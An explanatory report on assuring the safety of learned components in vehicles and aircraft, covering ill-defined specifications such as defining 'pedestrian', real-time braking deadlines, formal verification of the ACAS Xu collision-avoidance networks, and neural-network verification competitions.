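# Assuring the Safety of Machine-Learning Components with Ill-Defined Specifications and Real-Time Constraints

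## Why a missing specification and a deadline make safety hard to show

Cars, aircraft and trains increasingly contain learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Many of these components have to respond within milliseconds or seconds. The standard example is automatic emergency braking, in which a camera delivers images, a trained detector reports any pedestrians with a confidence value, and an ordinary program applies the brakes if a pedestrian is too close. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine-learning systems, reduces automated braking to the learned detector and the rule-based controller. Even this small system can violate its safety requirements when pedestrians vary in size or clothing, or when the light or weather changes.

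To show that such a system is safe, its developers need a specification that states what the component must do for every input it may receive. They also need assurance that the output arrives before the deadline, the latest moment at which a response is still useful or safe. Engineers have long experience with both for hand-written software. For a learned component, the specification is usually ill-defined, meaning that it leaves the correct output undecided for some real inputs or relies on a concept that nobody can define in terms of the sensor data. Many measures that compensate for a weak specification take time, and the deadline leaves little time for them.

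### From hazard to evidence

Conventional safety engineering starts with possible harms and works down to the system's parts. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps, beginning with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could contribute to an accident. For emergency braking, the hazards would include a missed detection, where the system fails to report a pedestrian, and a false activation, where the car brakes hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Engineers then estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, build the system to meet them, test it, and monitor it in service.

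In the car industry, the ISO 26262 standard gives these steps a fixed form. Engineers refine the top-level requirements, called safety goals, into functional and technical requirements, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. People draw the process as a V, with the refinements going down the left arm and the tests going up the right, each level of testing matched to a level of requirements. A rating from A to D, set by the risk, determines how rigorously engineers must treat each requirement. Because every step leaves a record, an engineer can trace a piece of code up to the requirement it serves and the hazard behind that requirement, or down to the test that covers it. The end product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment.

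In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed whether each software requirement in ISO 26262 still applies to machine learning. They found the problem on the left side of the V model, where the standard assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each refinement against the one above. A requirement such as "detect pedestrians in the vehicle's path" can be passed down to the software level unchanged. The next refinement should be a set of rules for recognising a pedestrian, but no such rules exist. The developers instead have a training set, which is finite and may be unrepresentative, whereas a specification is useful because it covers an unlimited number of inputs. Training does not count as a check either, because the finished model fits its training data by construction.

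Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the standard's methods this rules out. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods and grades each as recommended or highly recommended, depending on the risk rating. Weighting the methods by grade, they calculated that about half remain usable when there is no specification but people can interpret the implementation (50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods). When there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods remain. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods are usable. These percentages do not measure how much each method contributes to safety.

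### The word "pedestrian"

Salay and Czarnecki then tried to write the missing definition of a pedestrian, which would determine whether the detector should answer yes or no for each camera image. A condition is sufficient if every image that satisfies it should get a yes, and necessary if every image that should get a yes satisfies it. A complete definition must be both. Their candidate for a sufficient condition is an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Such an object is very probably a pedestrian, though a shop-window mannequin would also satisfy the condition. The condition isn't necessary, because it excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a signpost. For a necessary condition, they offer a height below eight feet, which rules out most lamp posts but not dustbins.

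Better wording would not fix the specification. An engineer can write the condition about legs and torso in formal logic, but this replaces one undefined concept with four undefined predicates, Leg, Arm, Torso and Head. The detector's input is an array of pixel values, and nobody has defined these predicates over pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other companies, tried to specify "pedestrian" using a dictionary, without success. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. "Person" alone would include them, but the dictionary explains "person" by "human", and replacing words with their definitions never leads to anything that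 a program could measure in an image. The group admits that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters more here because developers use machine learning for exactly those tasks where the concept is far removed from the data. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, used a definition closer to traffic law, which counts everyone in the road as a pedestrian except riders and people occupying a vehicle. This definition includes wheelchair users if a wheelchair is not a vehicle, but whether it includes somebody about to step off the kerb depends on where the road ends.

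People can point out a pedestrian in an image even if they cannot define one in pixels. The labelled dataset therefore serves as part of the specification, capturing intent that the written requirements leave out. Delseny and colleagues conclude that developers should hold the dataset to the same demands as written requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency, and should also make it representative of the real environment. The National Academies go further and treat the training examples as the component's specification.

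A training set is still no substitute for a specification, because examples settle the right answer only at the points they cover. Between those points, according to the National Academies, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. Some learning algorithms make that hard to ensure. The labels are also imperfect. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. The figure may differ for street scenes, but a dataset used as a specification will contain some contradictions of this sort.

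Engineers can still write a partial specification, a constraint that every correct input-output pair must satisfy but that does not determine a single output. The height limit is one example. Another is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same after a change g to the image, such as shifting the scene one pixel to the right or adding snow, so that F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Beyond the design phase, developers can use these constraints to select data, train the model, test it and check its outputs on the road. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car could fall back on the crude rule and treat any object under eight feet as a pedestrian. The rule is far too cautious for general use, but engineers can verify it.

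### Hazards without a fault

A detector can overlook a wheelchair user even when the camera and processor work and the program runs as written. The car industry therefore has two standards. One of them, ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, whether from a dead sensor or a programming error. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe.

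ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers what that assumption leaves out, under the name safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It addresses hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance in a system that has no fault. In its accident model, a condition on the road triggers an existing weakness. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The standard tells developers to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and a validation target to support it, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, but it lets them choose the number. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) marks it for revision, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the vocabulary part of a new ISO 26262, was a working draft in March 2026.

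ISO 21448 uses one term, "insufficiency of specification", for gaps that differ considerably in practice. When a concept such as "pedestrian" is undefined, two careful people can disagree about what is in the same image. Czarnecki and Salay propose measuring this disagreement by how often labellers contradict one another. Collecting more images will not resolve it until someone decides how to label them.

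An incomplete list of situations is a different problem. Everybody agrees that someone in dark clothing who steps out from behind a van at night is a pedestrian, but nobody thought to include that situation. The remedy is to list situations and collect evidence for each. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) does this for pedestrian detection with a set of "slices" that includes night, people partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and dense crowds. It ties each slice to something a program can compute, such as mean brightness for night. A developer can then see that a test set contains very few images with glare. However, the list can still omit situations its compilers did not foresee, and some of the signals depend on the technology under test. Hüger's prototype recognises a dense crowd by the number of people detected, so a detector that misses people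 in crowds will also undercount the crowds.

Even when a car perceives everything correctly, people still disagree about what it should do. Suppose an adult stands at the kerb, facing the road and looking at a phone. The car could brake, slow down or carry on, and reasonable drivers do all of these. If the car brakes for everyone at a kerb, it will cause rear-end collisions, but if it never does, it will eventually hit someone. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". The answer does have to come from such judgments, but the definition gives an engineer nothing to test against.

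Verification checks that a component meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that meeting those requirements makes the system safe in real use. For example, a detector might be required to find 99% of standing adults within 40 metres in daylight. A test on new images can verify this, and the detector may pass. Validation should reveal that the requirement omits children, wheelchair users and darkness. When a specification is ill-defined, verification covers only the part that was written down, and validation has to cover the rest.

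A runtime monitor checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal state during operation and can trigger a fallback, a simpler behaviour for when the learned component is not trustworthy. Monitors commonly check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Monitoring compensates for gaps that testing did not find, but it also has a specification problem, because somebody has to define what counts as unfamiliar. The National Academies point out that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some other respect, the monitor may not detect that it is new.

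One line of research supplies a specification afterwards, when the component estimates a number. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts. For each true state x of the vehicle, such as its position in the lane, a contract M gives the set M(x) of outputs that the perception module may return. Engineers then prove that the car stays in its lane as long as every output falls inside the set. The proof needs only a limit on the estimate's error, not a definition of a lane in pixels. It holds only in environments where the real module stays within that limit, and a yes-or-no classification such as "pedestrian or not" has no comparable margin of error.

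### Latency as distance

Real-time engineers classify deadlines by what happens when one is missed. Missing a hard deadline means the computing system has failed (*Real-Time Parallel Programming*, 2023), while missing a soft one makes the result worse but still acceptable. *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) gives aircraft flight control as an example of a hard deadline and online media streaming as an example of a soft one. Many systems in cars and aircraft fall in between. Lee (2023), in *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages*, describes weakly hard systems, which can tolerate occasional misses as long as the developers state how many.

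In a braking system, latency, the time from an event in the world to the system's response, adds to the distance a car needs to stop. A car at 70 km/h covers 19.4 metres per second, so each 100 milliseconds of latency adds 1.9 metres. Once the brakes act, with a constant deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs v²/2a, or about 24 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the car has a little over 6 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.33 seconds. Exposing the image, running the network, deciding and building up brake pressure must all finish by that deadline.

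| Latency | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Result for a pedestrian 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.9 m | 25.6 m | stops 4.4 m short |
| 200 ms | 3.9 m | 27.5 m | stops 2.5 m short |
| 300 ms | 5.8 m | 29.5 m | stops 0.5 m short |
| 400 ms | 7.8 m | 31.4 m | impact at about 17 km/h |
| 500 ms | 9.7 m | 33.4 m | impact at about 26 km/h |

Because the car loses half of its speed in the last quarter of the braking distance, missing the deadline by about 70 milliseconds already means an impact at 17 km/h. The deadline also depends on the situation. At 50 km/h, the deadline for the same pedestrian is 1.3 seconds. At 70 km/h and a distance of 20 metres, no computer could prevent a collision, since even instant braking ends in an impact at about 27 km/h. The deadline therefore depends on the specification as well, which must state the speeds and distances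 at which the system has to prevent a collision. These limits are part of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, for which the developers design the system. Engineers can divide up the available time only once these limits are stated. They can then use worst-case execution time analysis to check whether the software fits its share.

The two problems interact because efforts to reduce detection errors often use up part of the time budget. A larger network may make fewer mistakes but usually takes longer to run on the same hardware. If a monitor needs 50 milliseconds after each detection, the car travels a metre in that time. To suppress false activations, designers might wait for two further images to confirm a pedestrian, but at ten images a second this takes 200 milliseconds, more than half of the 0.33 seconds available. A late result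 has the same effect on the brake controller as a missed detection, because in both cases no pedestrian appears on its input for an interval. A weakly hard design can tolerate both only if the misses are scattered, and a detector that misses a half-hidden person in one image is quite likely to miss the same person in the next. Developers also change their minds about the balance between accuracy and speed. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) reports that practitioners named both accuracy and latency as performance concerns, and it lists shifting performance goals among the difficulties.

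Slowing down when the system is uncertain can recover some of the time. The National Academies give the example of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system cannot identify, and recommend that the car slow down as it moves closer. By the arithmetic above, slowing from 70 to 50 km/h roughly quadruples the time available at 30 metres. But the car would then also slow down for plastic bags, which brings back the question of what the right action is.

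### What developers could not specify

Two 2023 interview studies from Gothenburg describe how these problems looked from inside companies. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022, with 19 people at five companies, among them product owners, test engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer. Nearly all of them discussed how hard it is to break requirements down. They could turn a safety goal into a rough accuracy figure for perception, but not that figure into requirements on the data and its annotation, the labels that people attach to each image. One participant said that the classical descent through the V would be impossible for an autonomous vehicle. Another asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians, whether by size in the image, by surroundings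 or by variety among the children. A third wondered whether a detector that finds every pedestrian would be good enough if half of its alarms were false. Annotators had trouble even deciding which lane a car is in while it changes lanes.

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people, most from automotive and telecommunications companies and two from universities. The interviewees had instructions to collect data "under varying weather conditions" but could not tell how much rain, snow or darkness that meant. Monitors were just as hard to specify, because the interviewees did not know which confidence score would indicate a correct classification, and some could not inspect the model because the supplier kept the details secret. The interviewees also confirmed that monitoring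 can conflict with deadlines. Computers in cars have little spare capacity, and a monitor can compromise the timing of the system it protects. One interviewee added that a second check lowers the share of real objects that are accepted.

Both samples are small and were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and the two teams overlap, so the studies are evidence of what kinds of difficulty existed, not of how common they were. They also predate some current guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, though the assurance method AMLAS was already available. In a 2025 literature survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins still found that AMLAS calls for safety requirements for a learned component without showing in detail how to write them or judge whether they suffice.

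The National Academies also found that year that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical training discounts rare events. Their research agenda lists ten gaps. Developers lack tools for specifying what data a component needs, and public benchmark datasets exist for very few safety-critical applications. Judging by the 2023 round of the field's annual competition, formal verification could handle only neural networks orders of magnitude smaller than those used for perception. Most evaluations still measure a model's accuracy on its own task, and almost no methods exist for testing the complete system in its real environment. Any estimate of how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs assumes that the unfamiliar examples in the test resemble those the system will meet on the road. Nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use,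 and better tools may not change that.

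## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a small network

Some learned components, such as the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, have a nearly complete specification. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of airborne collision avoidance systems. Once a second, its horizontal logic compares the position and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) with those of another (the intruder) and advises the ownship to turn or carry on. Engineers first computed the best advice for millions of situations and stored it in a table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Because they have the table, they can look up the intended output, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector. The inputs are a few physical quantities, so a requirement such as "turn if the intruder is close and straight ahead" can be written as a set of inequalities that a program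 can check for every possible input.

### From a table to 45 networks

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the angle between the two headings, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

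The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to new situations with known probabilities and every outcome has a penalty. A program works backwards through the model to score each advisory in each situation, balancing collisions against needless alerts. The resulting table fills hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version thinned out by a factor of 180, which still held 120 million situations with five scores each and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted the system to run on existing hardware, where they considered anything under 120 megabytes acceptable. Memory is still scarce on aircraft, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen,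 Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 megabytes as the memory of the latest variants of one flight management computer.

A neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Julian and colleagues trained it with a loss function that penalized errors more heavily if they could change which advisory scored best. The network still disagreed with the table in 2% of situations, but in 1.5 million simulated encounters it led to fewer near mid-air collisions, probably because it interpolates smoothly where the table jumps from one stored situation to the next.

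The network was too slow, though, taking 50 times as long as the table. One pass took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but aircraft computers are slower and must complete hundreds of passes in the one second between advisories. The system needs that many because it evaluates several possible positions to allow for sensor error, looks ahead to estimate how long an advisory would last, and handles up to 30 intruders. Removing connections from the network did not help enough, because the advice changed markedly once more than about 60% of them were gone. Julian and colleagues instead trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Only one network runs in any given situation, which made the system 3% faster than the table.

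Their small networks had six hidden layers of 45 units each. The networks that other researchers later verified have six hidden layers of 50 units each, or about 13,000 weights per network. Such a network performs the same additions and multiplications on every pass, so its worst-case execution time is comparatively easy to bound.

The smaller networks initially had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. After two changes to the training data, the rate fell to 1.45, practically the same as the table's, although the system reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. These rates are averages over sampled encounters. Because a network is a continuous function with infinitely many possible inputs, a simulation can miss a small region where the advice is wrong.

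### How a verifier reaches a proof

Formal verification covers all of those inputs with a mathematical argument. The engineer states a property as a set of constraints on the inputs and a constraint that the outputs must then satisfy. For ACAS Xu, the input constraints might limit the intruder to a range of distances and directions straight ahead, and the output constraint might require that "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. The verifier then searches for an input that meets the input constraints but violates the output constraint. It either proves the property by showing that no such input exists or finds a counterexample that the engineer can run through the network.

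The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a value z, then outputs max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). A unit is active when z is positive and outputs z, and inactive when z is negative and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but the pattern changes with the input.

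A network small enough to verify by hand has one input x between 0 and 4, two hidden units and one output:

a = max(0, x − 1), b = max(0, 3 − x), y = a + b

Suppose the property is that y is at least 1 for every permitted x. The check that needs the least computation propagates bounds from layer to layer. Since x lies between 0 and 4, both x − 1 and 3 − x lie between −1 and 3. Both a and b therefore lie between 0 and 3, and y lies between 0 and 6. These bounds are correct but too loose to show whether y can fall below 1. They are loose because they allow a and b to be zero at the same time, which doesn't happen for any value of x.

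The verifier therefore splits the problem. If a is inactive, x is at most 1. Then 3 − x is at least 2, so b must be active and needs no split of its own. If a is active, x lies between 1 and 4, and b could still be either active or inactive, so the verifier splits again. Each case now has a linear formula:

| Range of x | a | b | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 − x | 3 − x | 2 to 3 |
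| 1 to 3 | x − 1 | 3 − x | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | x − 1 | 0 | x − 1 | 2 to 3 |

The three cases cover every permitted input, and y is at least 2 in all of them, which proves the property. If the engineer had required y to be at most 2.5, the row for x between 0 and 1 would give a counterexample. At x = 0, the network computes a = 0, b = 3 and y = 3.

With two units there were four possible cases, and the bounds ruled out one. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verification is practical only if the bounds rule out nearly all of them. No known method guarantees this for every network, since the problem is NP-complete.

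### The first proofs, and what they left out

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, were the first to verify networks of this size. Their tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five corrections have not resolved it. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the tighter bounds then determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

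Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the 45 prototype networks. For one property, their tool proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Some proofs took days of computing, including 50 hours for one property of a single network.

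One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and the tool found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property needed correcting. Even in a well-specified task, engineers' first attempt at a requirement can be wrong, and the verifier only checks whether the network satisfies the requirement as written.

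Ten properties also leave most of the table unchecked. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, take the table as the specification and demand agreement with all of it. They use a construction called a Safety Net, in which a program runs the network on every situation in the table and stores the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In operation, this stored advice overrides the network's. The networks in the best designs reproduce at least 97% of the table, so the list of exceptions stays short. Even a poor network would be safe in the sense of matching the whole table, but it would need a longer list.

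They demonstrated this on simplified open-source versions of the collision avoidance logic, whose tables are up to four orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. Their guarantee also holds only at the table's grid points. Real positions and speeds fall between these points, so the system would have to round its inputs to the grid, as the original table does.

Agreement with the table is verification in the strict sense, but the table is the product of a model and a choice of costs. An aircraft operator wants the two aircraft not to collide, and neither the ten properties nor perfect agreement with the table establishes that they will not. Each covers a single decision, whereas an encounter is a series of decisions, each of which moves the aircraft and changes the next input.

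### Working backwards from a collision

Engineers call a proof about a single decision open-loop and a proof about the whole sequence of decisions closed-loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks over their full range of speeds and angles. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system would face much harder conditions, so one that fails under these assumptions cannot be safe in general.

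A collision here means that the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the networks are not yet in use. The question is whether any path from such a start leads to a collision, with positions checked once a second.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, because simulating forwards would mean trying infinitely many starting points. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each cell, they assumed a last advisory and computed exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They could do this because the motion during one second of a known turn follows linear equations, which a program can invert.

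Many of these earlier states are impossible, because the network would have given different advice there. To find out which, Bak and Tran altered the system to round its inputs to a grid before they reach the network. Each region then contains finitely many distinct inputs, so the program can run the network on all of them. It discards the states where the network's output differs from the assumed advisory, and traces the rest back another second. If no states remain, no path leads to that collision cell. If a state turns up beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a complete path to a collision. It replays that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the collision disappears, the program halves the grid spacing and tries again.

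The method only runs the networks and does not analyze their ReLUs, so it can handle networks of any size, as long as the network has few inputs.

The attempt at a full proof failed, usually within a minute, because the original networks caused collisions. In one encounter, an ownship flying at about 154 km/h meets an intruder flying at 1,220 km/h. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 94 metres apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this case.

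In another, more worrying encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind after the ownship has already cleared its path. On their initial courses, the two would have passed about 1.3 kilometres apart, but the collision avoidance system causes a collision. When the aircraft are 16.6 kilometres apart, it advises a right turn and keeps the ownship turning for most of a minute, until the ownship is back in the intruder's path and 77 metres from the intruder. In a third encounter, the advice switches abruptly from weak left to strong right just before the collision, when the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

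Because many failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried restricting its speed. They proved that no collision can occur at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a large server, and it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. Using the original networks, they found another collision at 964 feet per second.

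Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations without sensor noise, drawing speeds and angles evenly from the permitted ranges. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, most batches contained none. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

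These results show that a network can satisfy many of its open-loop properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. They concern an early prototype and rather extreme encounters, so they do not give a collision rate for any system in service. They also do not establish whether the fault arose in the compression or was already in the table. As a possible remedy, Bak and Tran suggest building their method's rounding into the product. A proof about the rounded system would then apply to the real one, though its advice would usually be slightly worse.

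### What verifiers could do in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools, which have improved greatly since 2017. Eight teams submitted tools to the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 ranking listed thirteen tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, solved 94% of these problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 92%, ahead of the French tool PyRAT with 79%.

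For ACAS Xu, the organisers posed 186 problems based on the ten properties from 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds each. All three leading tools solved every problem, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. These included the problems on which Reluplex had run out of time, although the 2026 tools also had graphics processors.

The best tools still propagate bounds and split cases, but they use tighter bounds. They enclose each unit between two straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range, so the bounds keep track of how the units depend on the input. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then max(0, z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the toy network, l is −1 and u is 3 for both units. The upper lines are 3x/4 for a and 3(4 − x)/4 for b, which add up to 3. With a slope of 1, the lower lines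 are x − 1 and 3 − x, which add up to 2. So y lies between 2 and 3, which is its exact range, and the tool has proved the property without splitting. With a slope of 0, the lower bound would have been 0, which would not have proved the property. α,β-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes before it splits.

These bounds also let verifiers handle larger networks than the National Academies' assessment of the 2023 competition suggests. The 2026 problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on five sets of problems.

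| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
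| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are weak evidence about typical images, because the organisers of some sets deliberately removed the easy cases. The size of a network also does not determine how hard a problem is. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest classifier, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but none of the properties of the much smaller traffic sign networks.

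Rounding errors can also make a proof unreliable. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their tool's floating-point calculations did not guarantee a correct result. Counterexamples can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a property requires an output of at most 1, and a tool finds an input for which it computes 1.00005. Different software might add the same numbers in a different order and compute 0.99998.

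Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and recomputed the output with fixed reference software. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not really settle them, since the reference software also rounds.

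Nobody checks the proofs themselves, and the organisers generally do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be right, but the designers of this set had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound tools. Across the main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. For a safety case, a tool would ideally output its proof in a form that a simple, separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

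### From five numbers to an image

The main problem with camera images is that nobody can write down the property to be proved, and faster tools do not solve this. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs once the previous advisory and the vertical time are fixed, and a range for each input describes a meaningful set of encounters. The large image classifier has 150,528 inputs, each the brightness of one colour at one pixel. No set of ranges for these inputs describes "all images with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead".

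Researchers therefore verify a substitute called local robustness. They take one image I that the network classifies correctly and allow every pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε. The property requires the same classification for every image I′ within these limits:

if |I′ₚ − Iₚ| ≤ ε for every pixel value p, then F(I′) = F(I)

This is an invariant, like those of Salay and Czarnecki. It helps against small disturbances such as sensor noise and against attackers who alter pixels imperceptibly. But each proof covers only one image and slightly altered copies of it. A typical ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. If the same pedestrian puts on a different coat or takes one step, many pixels change by far more than that. A robust detector can also be wrong, for example if it misses a wheelchair user in an image and in every slightly altered copy of it.

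One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses the movement of a camera in a room instead of pixel changes. The leading tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny. One example is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond.

Developers can make a network verifiable by training it specifically for robustness, but this lowers its accuracy, and the loss grows quickly with the size of the disturbances it must withstand. Konstantin Kaulen contributed several such networks to the competition, including classifiers for small photographs in ten classes. One that he trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, a network of the same design reached 57% accuracy, with proofs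 for 35%. A detector that is wrong this often would be unusable in an emergency braking system, even with proven robustness.

Another set of problems returns to a handful of meaningful inputs by using a second neural network to generate road images from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network. The property can then require the estimated distance to match the true one within a margin, which is much closer to what a driver needs than stability under pixel noise. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Researchers have applied the same idea to a camera that guides a taxiing aircraft. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Testing is needed to assess whether those include everything the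 camera will record on a real road, because the verifier cannot check this.

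## Bounding how long a neural network takes to run

The proofs about ACAS Xu hold no matter how long the networks take to run, but the aircraft needs a new advisory every second. Published speeds are usually averages. Christensen and colleagues timed their Safety Nets on a workstation, using 5,000 samples per subsystem, and measured means of 33 microseconds for horizontal advice and 57 for vertical. An average does not bound the slowest run, even on the same computer, so engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long the program can take on given hardware. Delseny and colleagues mentioned deterministic response times as a concern, but left them and other implementation questions outside the scope of their white paper.

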